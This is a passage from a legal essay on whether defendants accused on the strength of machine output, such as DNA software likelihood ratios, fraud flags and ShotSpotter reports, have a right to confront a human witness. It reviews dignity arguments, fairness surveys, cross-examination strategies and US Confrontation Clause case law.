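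European law has tried to secure human decisions directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The regulation would not help Coleman's defendant because, as Coleman notes, it does not cover the authorities' handling of personal data to prosecute crimes. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed to serve any of the purposes behind it, from accuracy to dignity. He thinks putting a human in the loop is no longer enough and the law should find other ways to support people's ability to act for themselves.

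### What counts as disrespect

Coleman concedes that dignity remains "ill-defined", although Supreme Court justices have invoked it in more than 900 opinions. He reproduces two scholars' attempts to classify the judicial uses, one listing five meanings and the other three. This vagueness matters because different meanings can support different rules. If dignity means having room to make one's own choices, a defendant who would rather not face anyone should be allowed not to. If it means that others recognise one's worth, someone capable of recognition has to be involved. If it lies partly in bearing oneself with composure, a public accusation by a live witness may threaten it more than a printout does.

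Coleman relies mainly on inherent worth and partly on recognition. He answers the charge of vagueness with the common reply that people can recognise a violation of dignity without being able to define it. This is convincing in the case of guards tying a prisoner to a hitching post, a practice the Supreme Court condemned in 2002 as contrary to human dignity. It is less convincing for accusation by a machine, because people who have thought carefully about it disagree on whether it is an affront.

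The legal scholar Tal Zarsky doubts this claim, and wrote in 2013 that linking automation with a lack of dignity is "an anachronistic notion". Huq similarly suggested that what strikes people as dehumanising now may seem ordinary to their children. Zarsky's view may be less settled than the phrase suggests, since in 2017 he explained how one could connect the European right to a human decision with honour and respect. The affront could still be real, because customs settle much of what counts as an insult. An employer who dismisses someone by text message insults her today even if her grandchildren would not mind. But if the insult depends on custom, the case for a human witness could weaken as customs change, whereas Coleman bases that case on the worth that every person has.

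Some defendants might find it less humiliating to be accused by a machine. Coleman answers that the law could require both a human witness and access to the machine, and let each defendant waive what he does not want. That protects the defendant's choice, though the prosecution would have to find a witness he might then decline to question.

Confrontation can also be hard on the person who accuses. *Avoiding Confrontation* (2012) traces some of the modern doctrine to duelling, which courts once used to settle disputes and which concerned the fighters' status as well as the truth. It describes how the doctrine still assumes a relationship between accuser and accused that does not fit domestic violence, where the accuser may have good reason to fear the man she must face. Machine evidence largely avoids this problem, because an analyst who testifies about a DNA program rarely has a personal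 relationship with the defendant, so facing him is much easier for her than for a victim.

Having a technician read out a result may show the defendant no more respect than submitting a printout, and this is the objection to Coleman's view that I find hardest to answer.

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, whom Coleman cites, call the technician in a DNA case "merely a proxy" and say that cross-examining her is a weak test of the evidence. They were writing about reliability, but a proxy is an equally doubtful source of acknowledgement. If she has no opinion about the match and no power to withdraw it, a lawyer cannot get her to assert or disavow the accusation.

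Coleman would not accept such a witness, because he wants someone with real involvement in the case and rejects rubber-stamping. He also cites work warning that a system which only appears to have a human in it can itself injure people's dignity. His dignity argument therefore requires a genuine sign-off as well as testimony, since the witness must have reviewed the output and had the authority to reject it before she came to court.

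### Surveys of fairness

Coleman's claim about what respect requires is a moral one that no survey could settle. But his suggestion that a human witness guards against feelings of powerlessness is partly psychological, and researchers have tested something close to it by asking whether people think a decision is fairer when a human makes it.

An early example is Simmons (2018), *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*. Simmons recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them about a construction worker seeking bail on an armed robbery charge. He randomly assigned them to four versions of the hearing, in which the judge set bail at either $4,000 or $20,000 and either used her own judgment or accepted a computer program's recommendation. He chose amounts well below and well above what an earlier group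 had suggested, so that most people would disagree with the amount and their answers would reflect their view of the procedure.

| Bail | How the judge decided | Smith was treated "very fairly" | "Very" or "somewhat" fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Own judgment | 59% | 84% |
| $4,000 | Followed the program | 50% | 80% |
| $20,000 | Own judgment | 52% | 81% |
| $20,000 | Followed the program | 53% | 83% |

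The program made little difference. The largest gap was nine points, in the share who answered "very fairly" at the lower bail, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance with about 145 people in each group. When Simmons asked people to explain their ratings, only 60 of the 286 who commented on the versions with the program mentioned the computer. Of those, 43 thought it made the process fairer, often because they believed a computer has no prejudices, and 14 objected to it.

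Simmons acknowledged that he had tested the program under conditions that favored it. He told people that it was highly accurate, and nobody saw it make a mistake. He also compared only a judge who used a program with one who did not, so he never tested a decision made without a human.

Simmons also describes an unpublished study by A. J. Wang, who asked 3,369 people to rate judges who consulted an algorithm, sentencing guidelines or a psychologist. People who were told nothing about accuracy thought the algorithm was significantly less fair, but they also believed it was less accurate. When Wang told them the algorithm was the most accurate option, they preferred it 66 per cent of the time. When he told them it was only as accurate as the others, they still disapproved of it. This last result suggests that people, like Coleman, object to algorithms for some reason besides error. Unlike Coleman,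 most of them would choose the algorithm if it were more accurate.

A 2022 survey by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, which Coleman cites, found that involving a human made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. Like the other two surveys, it measured what people thought of a procedure. Simmons asked onlookers about an invented defendant, and nobody in his study had been accused or had met an accuser. A closer test of Coleman's psychological claim would study people accused by a machine, some with a human presenting the accusation and some without, and ask whether they felt anyone had taken them seriously.

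Waldman and Martin also found that human involvement raised perceived legitimacy even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. Coleman counts this gain as a benefit of human confrontation. But it could harm a defendant accused because of a program's error, since a courteous witness might make jurors more willing to accept that error.

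## What cross-examining a person reveals about a machine

A courteous witness does an innocent defendant less harm if his lawyer can use her testimony to show where the program went wrong. Whether he can depends on the kind of mistake and on what she knows. Roth calls the possible mistakes "black box dangers", the machine counterpart of the human weaknesses behind the hearsay rule. A machine's output may be false by design, unclear, or based on faulty analysis. The cause may be how the machine was built, its inputs, how someone operated it, or ordinary wear.

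### Whom to ask about which mistake

Some machines are built to mislead. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A technician who had tested thousands of those cars could have testified honestly that the readings were low. Cross-examination works better on the engineers, because they knew about the deception. A lawyer who asks them whether the software behaves differently during a test forces them to admit it or lie under oath, but the lawyer has to think of the question first. Machines can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Roth cites an experiment in which robots learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to a food source, and their designers could truthfully deny having taught them to do this.

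Unclear output can be correct and still mislead people. Roth imagines an eyewitness who says he is "damn sure" and means about 80 per cent sure, while the jurors take him to mean 99. A lawyer could clear this up by asking him. Software raises the same problem when it labels a DNA comparison "inconclusive". John Buckleton, who helped develop a DNA program called STRmix, testified in 2016 that he had chosen to treat any score between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, on a scale where 1 favours neither side. An analyst might use the word every day without knowing who set those limits. Ambiguity can also come from where an instrument is placed. A thermometer in front of an air vent may measure the air there correctly but mislead people about the temperature of the room, and the person to ask is whoever put it there.

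A machine's output is analytically unsound when it is wrong. A breath test may be wrong because the officer made a mistake. Alcohol left in the mouth after vomiting can produce a falsely high reading, so California requires the technician to watch the suspect for at least fifteen minutes beforehand, and a defence lawyer can usefully ask whether he did. But no officer could have explained the software of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester that New Jersey used. An expert read its source code and reported 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. A court still declined to exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false reading. The state's supreme court did require changes to the program.

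| Danger | Question that would expose it | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| False by design | Does the program behave differently when someone is testing it? | Developer |
| Inarticulate | What does the score mean, and who decided where "inconclusive" begins? | Statistician or developer |
| Inarticulate | Where was the device, and when did someone last calibrate it? | Operator |
| Unsound because of the input | Could the sample have picked up someone else's DNA? | Laboratory analyst |
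| Unsound because of the assumptions | On what cases did anyone test the program, and how often was it wrong? | Statistician, or an analyst whose laboratory ran the tests |
| Unsound because of the code | What mistakes have you corrected since it produced this result? | Developer |

No one person is likely to be able to answer every question in the table. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), a US body, argues in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that no single person has all the knowledge needed to show that an AI system does what its owner claims. A data scientist may have to describe the system's training data, and a developer may have to describe the features and weights she chose.

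### A flag for fraud

An invented example shows why the choice of witness matters. An agency runs a fraud-detection program on 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The program catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
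| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The program flags 2,880 people, and only 900 of them, or 31 per cent, have committed fraud. It catches nearly all the fraudulent claims, but there are so many honest claims that the 2 per cent it flags by mistake outnumber the fraudulent ones it catches.

Suppose one of the 2,880 flagged claimants appeals, and her lawyer questions the operator who ran the program. The operator says that she loaded the right file, used the current version and saw no error message. When asked how accurate the program is, she repeats what she learned in training, that it wrongly flags only 2 per cent of honest claimants. All of this is true, but anyone who hears it may conclude there is a 2 per cent chance that this claimant is honest, although 69 per cent of the people the program flagged are honest.

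The lawyer can reach the right figure by asking what the 2 per cent is a percentage of, how many claims the program screened, and how many of those were fraudulent. The operator can probably say how many were screened, but she cannot know how many were fraudulent, because that figure is not in the program or its manual. Someone would have to investigate a random sample of claims to estimate it. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the fraud rate. It would be 70 per cent if 5 per cent of claims were fraudulent instead of 1 per cent, and about 4 per cent if only one claim in a thousand were.

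The developer might do no better than the operator. If half the claims she tested her program on were fraudulent, about 98 per cent of its flags would have been correct, and she could say so on oath. The lawyer would need to know to ask what share of the test claims were fraudulent. Roth has a related worry about DNA software, which laboratories often test under ideal conditions and then use on the samples that human analysts find hardest.

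The agency's records on the 2,880 people would identify the 900 if it had investigated every case properly. But if it counts everyone who pays without appealing as a confirmed fraud, its records will make the program look far better than it is. The best witness is a statistician who has seen both the test results and an independent audit of the claims. She could give the 31 per cent just as easily in a written report, but if she says "2 per cent" in court, the lawyer can immediately ask what it is a percentage of.

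### Is the witness only a proxy?

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn argue in *Beyond the Witness* (2019) that the operator is the wrong target for cross-examination. If a craftsman made a chair that collapsed, its safety depended on his choices, so it makes sense to call him as a witness. If the chair came off a production line, the useful evidence is the design and the quality checks, and the worker who attached the legs can add little. Cheng and Nunn call evidence person-based when its value depends on a particular individual, and process-based when it depends on a standard routine. A shop receipt is process-based even though a clerk rang up the sale, because its value doesn't depend on which clerk did it.

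They put much laboratory evidence in the same class as the receipt. An analyst who handles many samples will hardly remember this one, so her testimony really comes from the written file. She may misunderstand the science, or decline to discuss anything except the computer's result. They therefore call questioning her a weak test. Calling her to court also takes her away from the laboratory, and if she fails to appear, the court may throw out a sound result, which they consider wholly disproportionate. They would rather let the defence examine the process itself, for instance by sending the laboratory disguised samples whose contents are known.

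They would still have some analysts testify. An analyst who compares two hairs under a microscope and declares a match is exercising her own judgment, so they would have her take the stand. They would not require this if she only prepared a hair for DNA sequencing and a computer determined the match using preset limits. They also accept that a live witness may be preferable when something unusual happened.

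Roth replied in *Beyond Cross-Examination* that evidence cannot be sorted so neatly. A DNA profile depends on machines, written rules about which peaks on a graph are real, and an analyst's decisions about when to depart from those rules. In *Roberts v. United States*, a rape case, an FBI analyst overrode the default setting for "stutter", the false peaks that appear when a laboratory copies DNA. The override determined whether the profile pointed to Roberts. A lawyer who thought of the profile as routine output might never have asked about the override.

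Roth's other example is the chemist in *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court case in which a laboratory had certified that a substance was cocaine. Cheng and Nunn regard the certificate as the product of a process, while Roth regards it as a machine's result combined with a person's sworn assurance that the machine was clean and properly calibrated. She agrees that questioning the chemist months later would probably achieve little, but she still wants someone to check the assurance, for example by making the laboratory keep its maintenance and contamination logs and hand them over. Although she defends courtroom safeguards in general, her remedy here is records, so she and Cheng and Nunn disagree less about the value of questioning laboratory staff than it appears.

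Roth trusts cross-examination of human witnesses less than Cheng and Nunn do. Cheng and Nunn imagine a professional perfume tester who decides by smell whether two fragrances are the same. If nobody has tested his accuracy, they would treat him as an ordinary witness and let the lawyers question him. Roth asks why the jury should not learn his error rate instead. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she extends this criticism to eyewitnesses, because questioning often fails to expose their sincere mistakes.

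Cheng and Nunn are right about the fraud flag, since the operator's honesty and diligence have nothing to do with the 31 per cent. Roth is right about *Roberts*, because someone has to decide whether evidence is routine, and the laboratory that wants to use it will usually say that it is. If that label excuses the analyst from answering questions, the defence may never discover that she changed a setting. Requiring laboratories to record every such change would solve much of the problem, but until they do, asking her takes little effort.

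Roth also argues more broadly against relying on cross-examination. Citing the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, she observes that it does not seem to have helped in any of the wrongful convictions that involved "junk science". This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a defendant whose lawyer exposed the bad science in time would probably have gone free and so would not be counted among the wrongful convictions. But these cases do show that cross-examination can fail, as it did when witnesses for the Post Office wrongly vouched for Horizon.

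### Two programs and one murder charge

In October 2011, someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy in his home in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, a former college soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother. According to Judge Catena's *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), investigators took dozens of DNA samples from the apartment and the boy's body and clothing. The laboratory ruled Hillary out as a source of every sample it could compare, except a mixture from beneath the fingernails of the boy's left hand, which held too little information to include or exclude him.

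The police laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics, which makes a program called TrueAllele. The company reported that the program had found no statistical support for a match, a result Catena described as inconclusive. Prosecutors later had the data run through STRmix, which produced a figure of 300,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed.

The figure of 300,000 is a likelihood ratio, which means that the data were that many times more probable if Hillary had contributed DNA than if a random person had. It is easily mistaken for odds of 300,000 to 1 that the DNA was his. The fraud flag has a likelihood ratio of 45, because it is 45 times as likely to appear on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one, yet most of the people it flags are honest. Likelihood ratios are much higher in DNA cases, and 300,000 would be strong evidence if it was correct, but jurors would still need a statistician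 to explain what it measured.

Catena held a hearing in July 2016 to decide whether to admit the STRmix result, and Buckleton, who had run the analysis, testified. His answers hurt the prosecution. STRmix needs six settings specific to the laboratory that produced the data, and a laboratory normally works them out by testing the program on its own samples. The New York State Police laboratory had not done this, so Buckleton had gathered data from other sources, chosen values himself, and relied on what he called the "forgiveness of the system" for small inaccuracies.

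One of those settings was the drop-in rate, which allows for stray traces of DNA that contaminate a sample. Buckleton had set it to zero because the laboratory had no figure of its own. A higher rate would have helped Hillary, since it would have allowed for the possibility that some of the genetic markers he shared with the mixture were stray. Buckleton had also calculated an older match statistic at the prosecution's request, and he told the court that it "doesn't do a fair job for the defendant" in circumstances like these.

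In August, Catena excluded both results. He accepted that STRmix was generally reliable but objected to its use on data from a laboratory that had never tested it. Hillary was acquitted the following month.

Conditions for cross-examination were good here. The witness, Buckleton, had helped write STRmix and had chosen the settings for this analysis himself, and he was candid. The defence had its own DNA expert, and the hearing dealt only with this evidence. An operator who had only loaded the data could not have explained the drop-in rate, and a developer who knew STRmix but not this analysis could have truthfully defended the program without exposing the analysis's faults. The defence could also ask Buckleton what he had known beforehand. In his first email to Buckleton, a prosecutor had said that seven markers in the mixture were consistent with the defendant and had asked for help putting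 a statistical weight on the result.

Some of the decisive information did not have to come from a witness. When the prosecution complained that it had had no chance to present evidence on these points, the court answered in *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016) that it had questioned the prosecutors in a telephone conference about the laboratory's testing. A list of the tests the laboratory had run would have revealed the same gap.

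Buckleton could not have told the court how STRmix performed on difficult samples from that laboratory, because nobody had found out. Neither he nor anyone else could have settled which program was right. Researchers can check whether a program wrongly links people to DNA mixtures they are known not to have contributed to. But as Roth explains, there is no true likelihood ratio to check the program's number against, so it is much harder to tell whether 300,000 should have been 30,000 or 3.

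The defence could have called Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele. Four days after the hearing, Perlin (2016), in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, accused the prosecution's side of misinterpreting the DNA. But his company was competing with STRmix for business, so jurors would have had to choose between two developers who each had a product to defend. Roth's suggested rule would avoid that choice by requiring a second program to agree before a case can go ahead. She thinks it would have ended the Hillary case before trial. Nobody would have had to work out why the programs differed. However, two programs that share a mistaken assumption could still agree.

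### What jurors do with the answers

Catena was a judge with an expert on each side and time to write ten pages. The best evidence about jurors comes from mock trials, in which researchers can make one expert's science weaker than another's and see whether people notice. *Individual versus group decision making* used this method and counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the expert who relied on the better study. Mock jurors were better at recognizing which expert had the stronger science when the cross-examination pointed out the flaws in the weaker science.

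Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether cross-examination helps. The researchers suggest that some found no benefit because they left out deliberation. In their own experiment, part of the benefit came from the jurors' discussions, which became more productive once the flaws were in the open. If they are right, a good question may help a real jury more than it helps people who answer a questionnaire alone.

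But the researchers knew what was wrong with the weaker science, so they could write a cross-examination that targeted its flaws. A defence lawyer facing a proprietary program usually doesn't know where the flaws are. The experiment therefore suggests that jurors can make use of good questions, but not how often lawyers will be able to ask them.

It also matters whether questioning makes jurors more discriminating or only more suspicious. If it cut the conviction rate from 70 to 50 per cent both when a program was right and when it was wrong, jurors would be no better at telling good output from bad. A useful experiment has to include both correct and incorrect output, as this one did.

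No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the same AI evidence with and without a human expert to present it. *The Message or the Messenger* (2025) used a case based on a real murder from the 1980s. Mock jurors read summaries of eleven witnesses' testimony, then one of five versions of a DNA expert's testimony, in which both sides questioned him. The versions differed in such things as how satisfying his explanation was, but he testified in all of them, so the results cannot show how jurors would have judged the DNA match without him.

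*Hypothetical Courtroom*, a 2026 experiment, comes closer to AI. Its participants read one of four accounts of a trial in which the defendant showed signs of psychopathy, and the researchers varied whether the expert had used AI. Again, every version included an expert. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), 199 Americans divided the fault for harm involving an AI system, and a third of them gave some of it to the system. When the researchers told them that the system could not legally bear any, its share often went to the victim or the user. Nobody in that experiment had to decide whether to believe the system, as jurors must with an algorithmic accusation.

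## Machine output and the right to confront witnesses

Buckleton came to Hillary's hearing because the prosecutors needed him to persuade the judge that the STRmix result was sound. The Confrontation Clause determines whether American prosecutors must produce a person at trial when they would rather rely on documents. Since 2009 the Supreme Court has held that they generally cannot use a forensic certificate without calling the analyst who signed it. But most lower courts have held that when a machine generates the result, there is no witness to confront.

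### The analyst behind the test

The modern rule comes from *Crawford v. Washington* (Scalia, 2004). Michael Crawford stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. Prosecutors played the jury her recorded statement to the police, although the defence had never had a chance to question her. The state's supreme court upheld the conviction because it found the statement reliable. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that prosecutors may not use an absent witness's testimonial statement unless she is unavailable and the defence had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine her.

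*Crawford* replaced *Ohio v. Roberts*, a 1980 precedent that let a judge admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed trustworthy enough. Scalia wrote that the Confrontation Clause requires courts to test reliability by cross-examination. The simplest argument for admitting a machine's results without a witness, that they are accurate, therefore fails. Anyone who thinks prosecutors need no witness for a laboratory instrument has to argue that nobody made a testimonial statement.

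In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used analysts' sworn certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts to testify. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to question them. It rejected Massachusetts's request for a different rule for neutral scientific testing, reasoning that a lawyer might usefully ask which tests the analysts ran, whether those tests risked error, and whether the analysts had the skill to interpret the results.

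In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had certified a driver's blood-alcohol level was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so prosecutors called a colleague who knew the method but had taken no part in the test. The Court held that a surrogate's testimony was not enough. The colleague could not describe what the analyst had done, expose any mistakes or lies, or tell the jury whether the analyst was on leave for misconduct.

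*Williams v. Illinois* (2012) left the law confused because no single rationale won a majority. A private laboratory had produced a DNA profile from a rape victim's swabs, and a state analyst who matched it to Sandy Williams testified without first-hand knowledge of the laboratory's work. Four of the five justices who voted against Williams thought the laboratory's findings merely explained the analyst's opinion. The fifth, Justice Clarence Thomas, rejected that reasoning, as did the four dissenters, but he considered the laboratory's report too informal to be testimonial.

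The U.S. Supreme Court resolved part of this disagreement in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Elizabeth Rast, a state laboratory analyst, had identified drugs that police seized in a shed where they found Jason Smith. She left the laboratory before the trial, so prosecutors called another expert, Greggory Longoni, who read her records and offered an "independent opinion" that matched hers on every item. The Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support his own opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them for their truth.

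That made Rast's statements hearsay, but the Clause applies only if they were also testimonial, and the Court left that question to the Arizona courts. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, observed that the Clause would not cover records that analysts keep mainly for accreditation or quality control, or as reminders to themselves. She also wrote that Longoni could properly have described how the laboratory generally worked. He could also have answered a hypothetical question about what would follow if certain facts were true, as long as the prosecution proved those facts separately.

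### Why a readout is not a statement

In all five cases, a person had said or written something about the defendant or the evidence. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court considered information that came from machines. Technicians had tested a driver's blood and found alcohol and PCP, a hallucinogenic drug. The laboratory's director, who had not run the tests, told the jury what the printouts meant, and the driver argued that he should have been able to question the technicians. The court held that the raw data were not the technicians' statements. It also held that the machines could not be "declarants", the legal term for those who make statements, because the federal hearsay rules define a declarant as a person.

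Another federal appeals court took the same view of instrument readings in *United States v. Moon* (2008), a cocaine case. It asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph, a device that separates a sample into its chemical components. But it regarded the conclusions a chemist draws from the readings as testimonial. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the case about the Google Earth tack, the defendant's confrontation argument failed along with his hearsay objection because no person had made the assertion.

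In *People v. Lopez* (2012), the California Supreme Court distinguished machine output from human statements. Virginia Lopez had killed a man in a road collision, and a colleague testified in place of the analyst who had measured the alcohol in her blood. Most of the laboratory's report consisted of chromatograph printouts, which the court held were not statements. The printouts did not show whose blood the machine had tested. A handwritten entry connected Lopez's name to the sample number, but the majority held that this entry was too informal to be testimonial.

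These rulings fit awkwardly with the reasoning in *Smith*. Longoni's opinion was worthless if Rast's notes were false, and a toxicologist's opinion is equally worthless if the chromatograph was wrong. But according to these courts, a chromatograph, unlike Rast, cannot be a witness. *Smith* may make that difference more useful to prosecutors. A prosecutor whose analyst is unavailable can give the raw data to a new expert and argue that the expert is relying on the instrument, not on the analyst. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in *Bullcoming* that the Court was not deciding whether a state could do this.

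The consequence becomes clear if a laboratory automates its blood tests one step at a time.

| How the laboratory works | Whom the Clause lets the defendant question |
|---|---|
| An analyst examines the blood and signs a report for the prosecution | That analyst |
| An analyst runs the blood through an instrument and certifies that she followed the procedure | That analyst |
| A technician loads the sample and keeps informal notes, and a toxicologist interprets the printout | The toxicologist, in courts that follow *Washington* and *Lopez* |
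| A robot loads the sample and software writes the conclusion | Possibly nobody |

In every row, the defendant is accused of driving with too much alcohol in his blood. His right to question someone shrinks as people do less of the work, and it may disappear when the software draws the conclusion itself. This could happen without anyone intending it, although Coleman notes that an exemption for machines would give the authorities a reason to automate further.

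The last row also shows why better performance does not solve the legal problem. A robot may handle blood more carefully than a technician, and the defendant may be better off with it. But under *Crawford*, being careful would not have excused the technician from testifying.

### Judges who looked for a person

Justice Goodwin Liu, dissenting in *Lopez*, warned that courts were gradually recreating, "through machines instead of magistrates", the old practice of producing evidence against the accused in his absence. In *Young v. United States* (2013), the highest court of the District of Columbia called it "too simplistic" to say that, because a machine had produced the data, DNA profiles were not hearsay. Coleman notes that the court seems to have relied on the human judgment that went into the results.

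That reasoning protects defendants as long as people make the judgments, but it would do little for someone accused on the basis of a program's output when the program itself decides which peaks on a graph are real and how many people contributed to a sample. *Young* therefore resists the rule about machines but does not solve the problem in the table's last row.

In *People v. John* (2016), New York's highest court also rejected the idea that DNA evidence is merely machine-generated, calling it "science fiction." According to Accurso's *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction*, the court later reversed a Queens store robbery conviction because the prosecution had not shown that the criminalist who testified was sufficiently involved in the final step, generating the DNA profile.

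The same court also decided how the right applies to a program in *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), a case about a man strangled in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord. The state laboratory considered the DNA mixture on the cord too complex to compare with the profile of the suspect, John Wakefield. Prosecutors had the data sent to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program produced a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion for the cord. For the mixture on the back of the victim's collar, the laboratory had estimated a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person would fit, while TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion.

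DiFiore, the chief judge, held that the TrueAllele report was testimonial. Prosecutors had requested it from Cybergenetics for the pending case against Wakefield, and had chosen the company because its method could produce a higher match statistic. But she rejected the defence's argument that the program's source code was the declarant and that its developer, Perlin, was only a surrogate. She wrote that nobody can cross-examine source code. An analyst had set the program's parameters, and both Perlin and the laboratory's analyst had answered questions at the trial.

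*Wakefield* shows that a court can classify a program's report as testimonial without treating the program as a witness, though this is easier when the developer testifies. In a separate opinion, Judge Jenny Rivera wrote that TrueAllele did not completely replace humans but came "pretty close". DiFiore relied partly on the analyst's choices, and future programs may leave analysts fewer choices to make.

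### The gunshot report

*Commonwealth v. Weeden*, a Pennsylvania case, shows that a defendant can lose the right to question someone even when a person helped produce the machine output. The case involved ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects possible gunfire and estimates where it came from. According to Todd (2023), two women told the police that Angelo Weeden had blocked their car in Pittsburgh and that they heard four shots as they drove away. Officers saw two apparent bullet holes in the car but found no physical evidence of gunfire at the scene. Weeden's witnesses said he had been with them, eating soup and playing video games.

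Prosecutors supported the women's account with a ShotSpotter summary that recorded two gunshots. They introduced it through a detective who knew the system but had not helped prepare the summary and was not sure whether a human reviewer had checked it. The jury convicted Weeden. Two lower courts held that he had nobody to confront, because a computer had generated the summary.

Chief Justice Debra Todd relied on a different ground. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's main test, whether a statement is testimonial depends on its primary purpose, and a statement made to help the police deal with an ongoing emergency, such as a 911 call, is not testimonial. Todd reasoned that ShotSpotter had collected its data to get officers to a shooting. The summary dated from more than six months later, but she compared printing it to copying a 911 recording. She added that the summary did not accuse Weeden or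 anyone else, since it recorded only that guns had gone off.

This last point is correct, so ShotSpotter's output became part of an algorithmic accusation only when the prosecution combined it with the women's testimony. The distinction mattered little for Weeden, because whether anyone had fired a gun there was in dispute.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, Wecht (2023) joined the decision reluctantly and argued that the lower courts were plainly wrong to think there was nobody to question. ShotSpotter's algorithms pass possible gunshots to trained reviewers in California, who listen to the recording, study the sound wave and decide within about a minute. ShotSpotter's summary included three audio recordings but only two confirmed shots, which Wecht took as evidence that a reviewer had rejected one. The company also warned users in the summary to treat it only as a starting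 point for an investigation and to look for corroboration such as shell casings, but the police had found none.

Wecht accepted that precedent required the court to admit the summary without the reviewer, but he thought the result guaranteed the opposite of a fair trial. He also noted that ShotSpotter's maker advertises its summaries to prosecutors as "Litigation Support". A system can have two purposes, and under the legal test a judge must pick the main one. If the court had decided that the main purpose was to produce trial evidence, the defendant could have asked the reviewer why she counted two shots when the women had heard four.

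Pennsylvania's highest court returned to the technology in May 2026 and held that ShotSpotter's alerts, combined with other factors, can justify an arrest (Hall, 2026, *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*). The Confrontation Clause applies to trials, not arrests, so this ruling does not resolve Wecht's complaint.

### Could a machine's report be testimony?

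Coleman and Roth both think the Confrontation Clause should cover at least some accusatory machine output, though only Coleman insists on a human witness. At a minimum, Coleman argues, courts should generally treat a machine's assertion as testimonial if it replaces one that would be testimonial coming from a human. A DNA report drafted by software would then have the same status as one drafted by an analyst.

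The hearsay definition on which *Washington* relied is an obstacle to the rule, but Coleman replies that evidence rules cannot limit a constitutional right. *Smith* gives him some support. Arizona had argued that its evidence rules allowed Longoni's testimony for a limited purpose, and the U.S. Supreme Court answered that such rules do not control the constitutional question. However, Kagan said that a long-established rule might shed light on the Clause's original meaning. She also described the Clause as limiting the use of statements by "people not in the courtroom", although the case did not require her to consider statements by anything else.

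The word "witnesses" is a harder obstacle. *Crawford* used Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary to define witnesses as those who "bear testimony". Coleman points out that the same dictionary offers a wider meaning, "That which furnishes evidence or proof", which would cover a chromatograph. It would also cover a bloodstained knife, which nobody thinks a defendant has a right to confront. A court that wants to include machines needs a reason to separate a printed conclusion from an ordinary object, and the most likely one is that the conclusion asserts something.

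*Crawford* describes testimony as a "solemn declaration or affirmation" that someone makes to prove a fact. Machine output seems to fail both parts of this definition, because a machine makes no solemn declarations and has no purposes of its own.

The objection about purpose is easier to answer. The Supreme Court judges a statement's purpose by how it appears from the outside, not by what the speaker privately intended. In *Wakefield* it was enough that prosecutors had ordered the report for a prosecution. The same reasoning would apply to a general-purpose language model that a police laboratory asks to write up a DNA match, because the laboratory has criminal trials in mind even if the model's developer never did.

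Solemnity is harder to find in machine output. *Crawford* did not require an oath, and Scalia noted that Cobham's statements against Raleigh were unsworn, but Cobham knew that he was speaking to the Crown's officials about treason. Software has no such understanding, which makes its output hard to call testimony. Roth's moral argument treats the same incapacity as a reason to want a human accuser.

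The law on children's statements adds to the difficulty. In *Ohio v. Clark* (2015), the Supreme Court said that statements by very young children will rarely be testimonial, partly because such children do not understand the criminal justice system. A program does not understand it either. Coleman makes this comparison and asks whether courts would need to revise their reasoning about children. Courts might instead distinguish programs from children because some forensic software is built to produce evidence for prosecutors.

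Coleman's minimum rule also has a gap where the machine outperforms the person. In *Wakefield*, TrueAllele's result for the shirt collar arguably replaced the laboratory's own statistic, but its result for the amplifier cord replaced nothing, because the laboratory had been unable to make the comparison. If the rule covered only replacements, the defendant would have a right to question someone about the collar, the weaker claim, but perhaps not about the cord, a claim no human could have made. Coleman would prefer that courts simply recognise that some technologies make testimonial assertions. That approach avoids this result but gives judges less guidance about where to stop. He suggests that readings from radar guns and thermometers might count as part of their operator's statement, and that security footage might be too passive to assert anything.

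He also suggests, as a fallback, attributing the machine's statement to a relevant person, such as an engineer who designed it, though he concedes that courts have shown little enthusiasm for this. An engineer who finished her work years before the crime has said nothing about the defendant. It is more plausible to attribute the report to the laboratory or company that commissioned it, put its name on it and sent it to the prosecutor, because its staff knew who the report was about and what it was for. This answers the objections about purpose and solemnity without treating software as a witness. But courts would have to accept that an organisation can make a testimonial statement, and then decide who must answer for it.

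### Will the Supreme Court reconsider?

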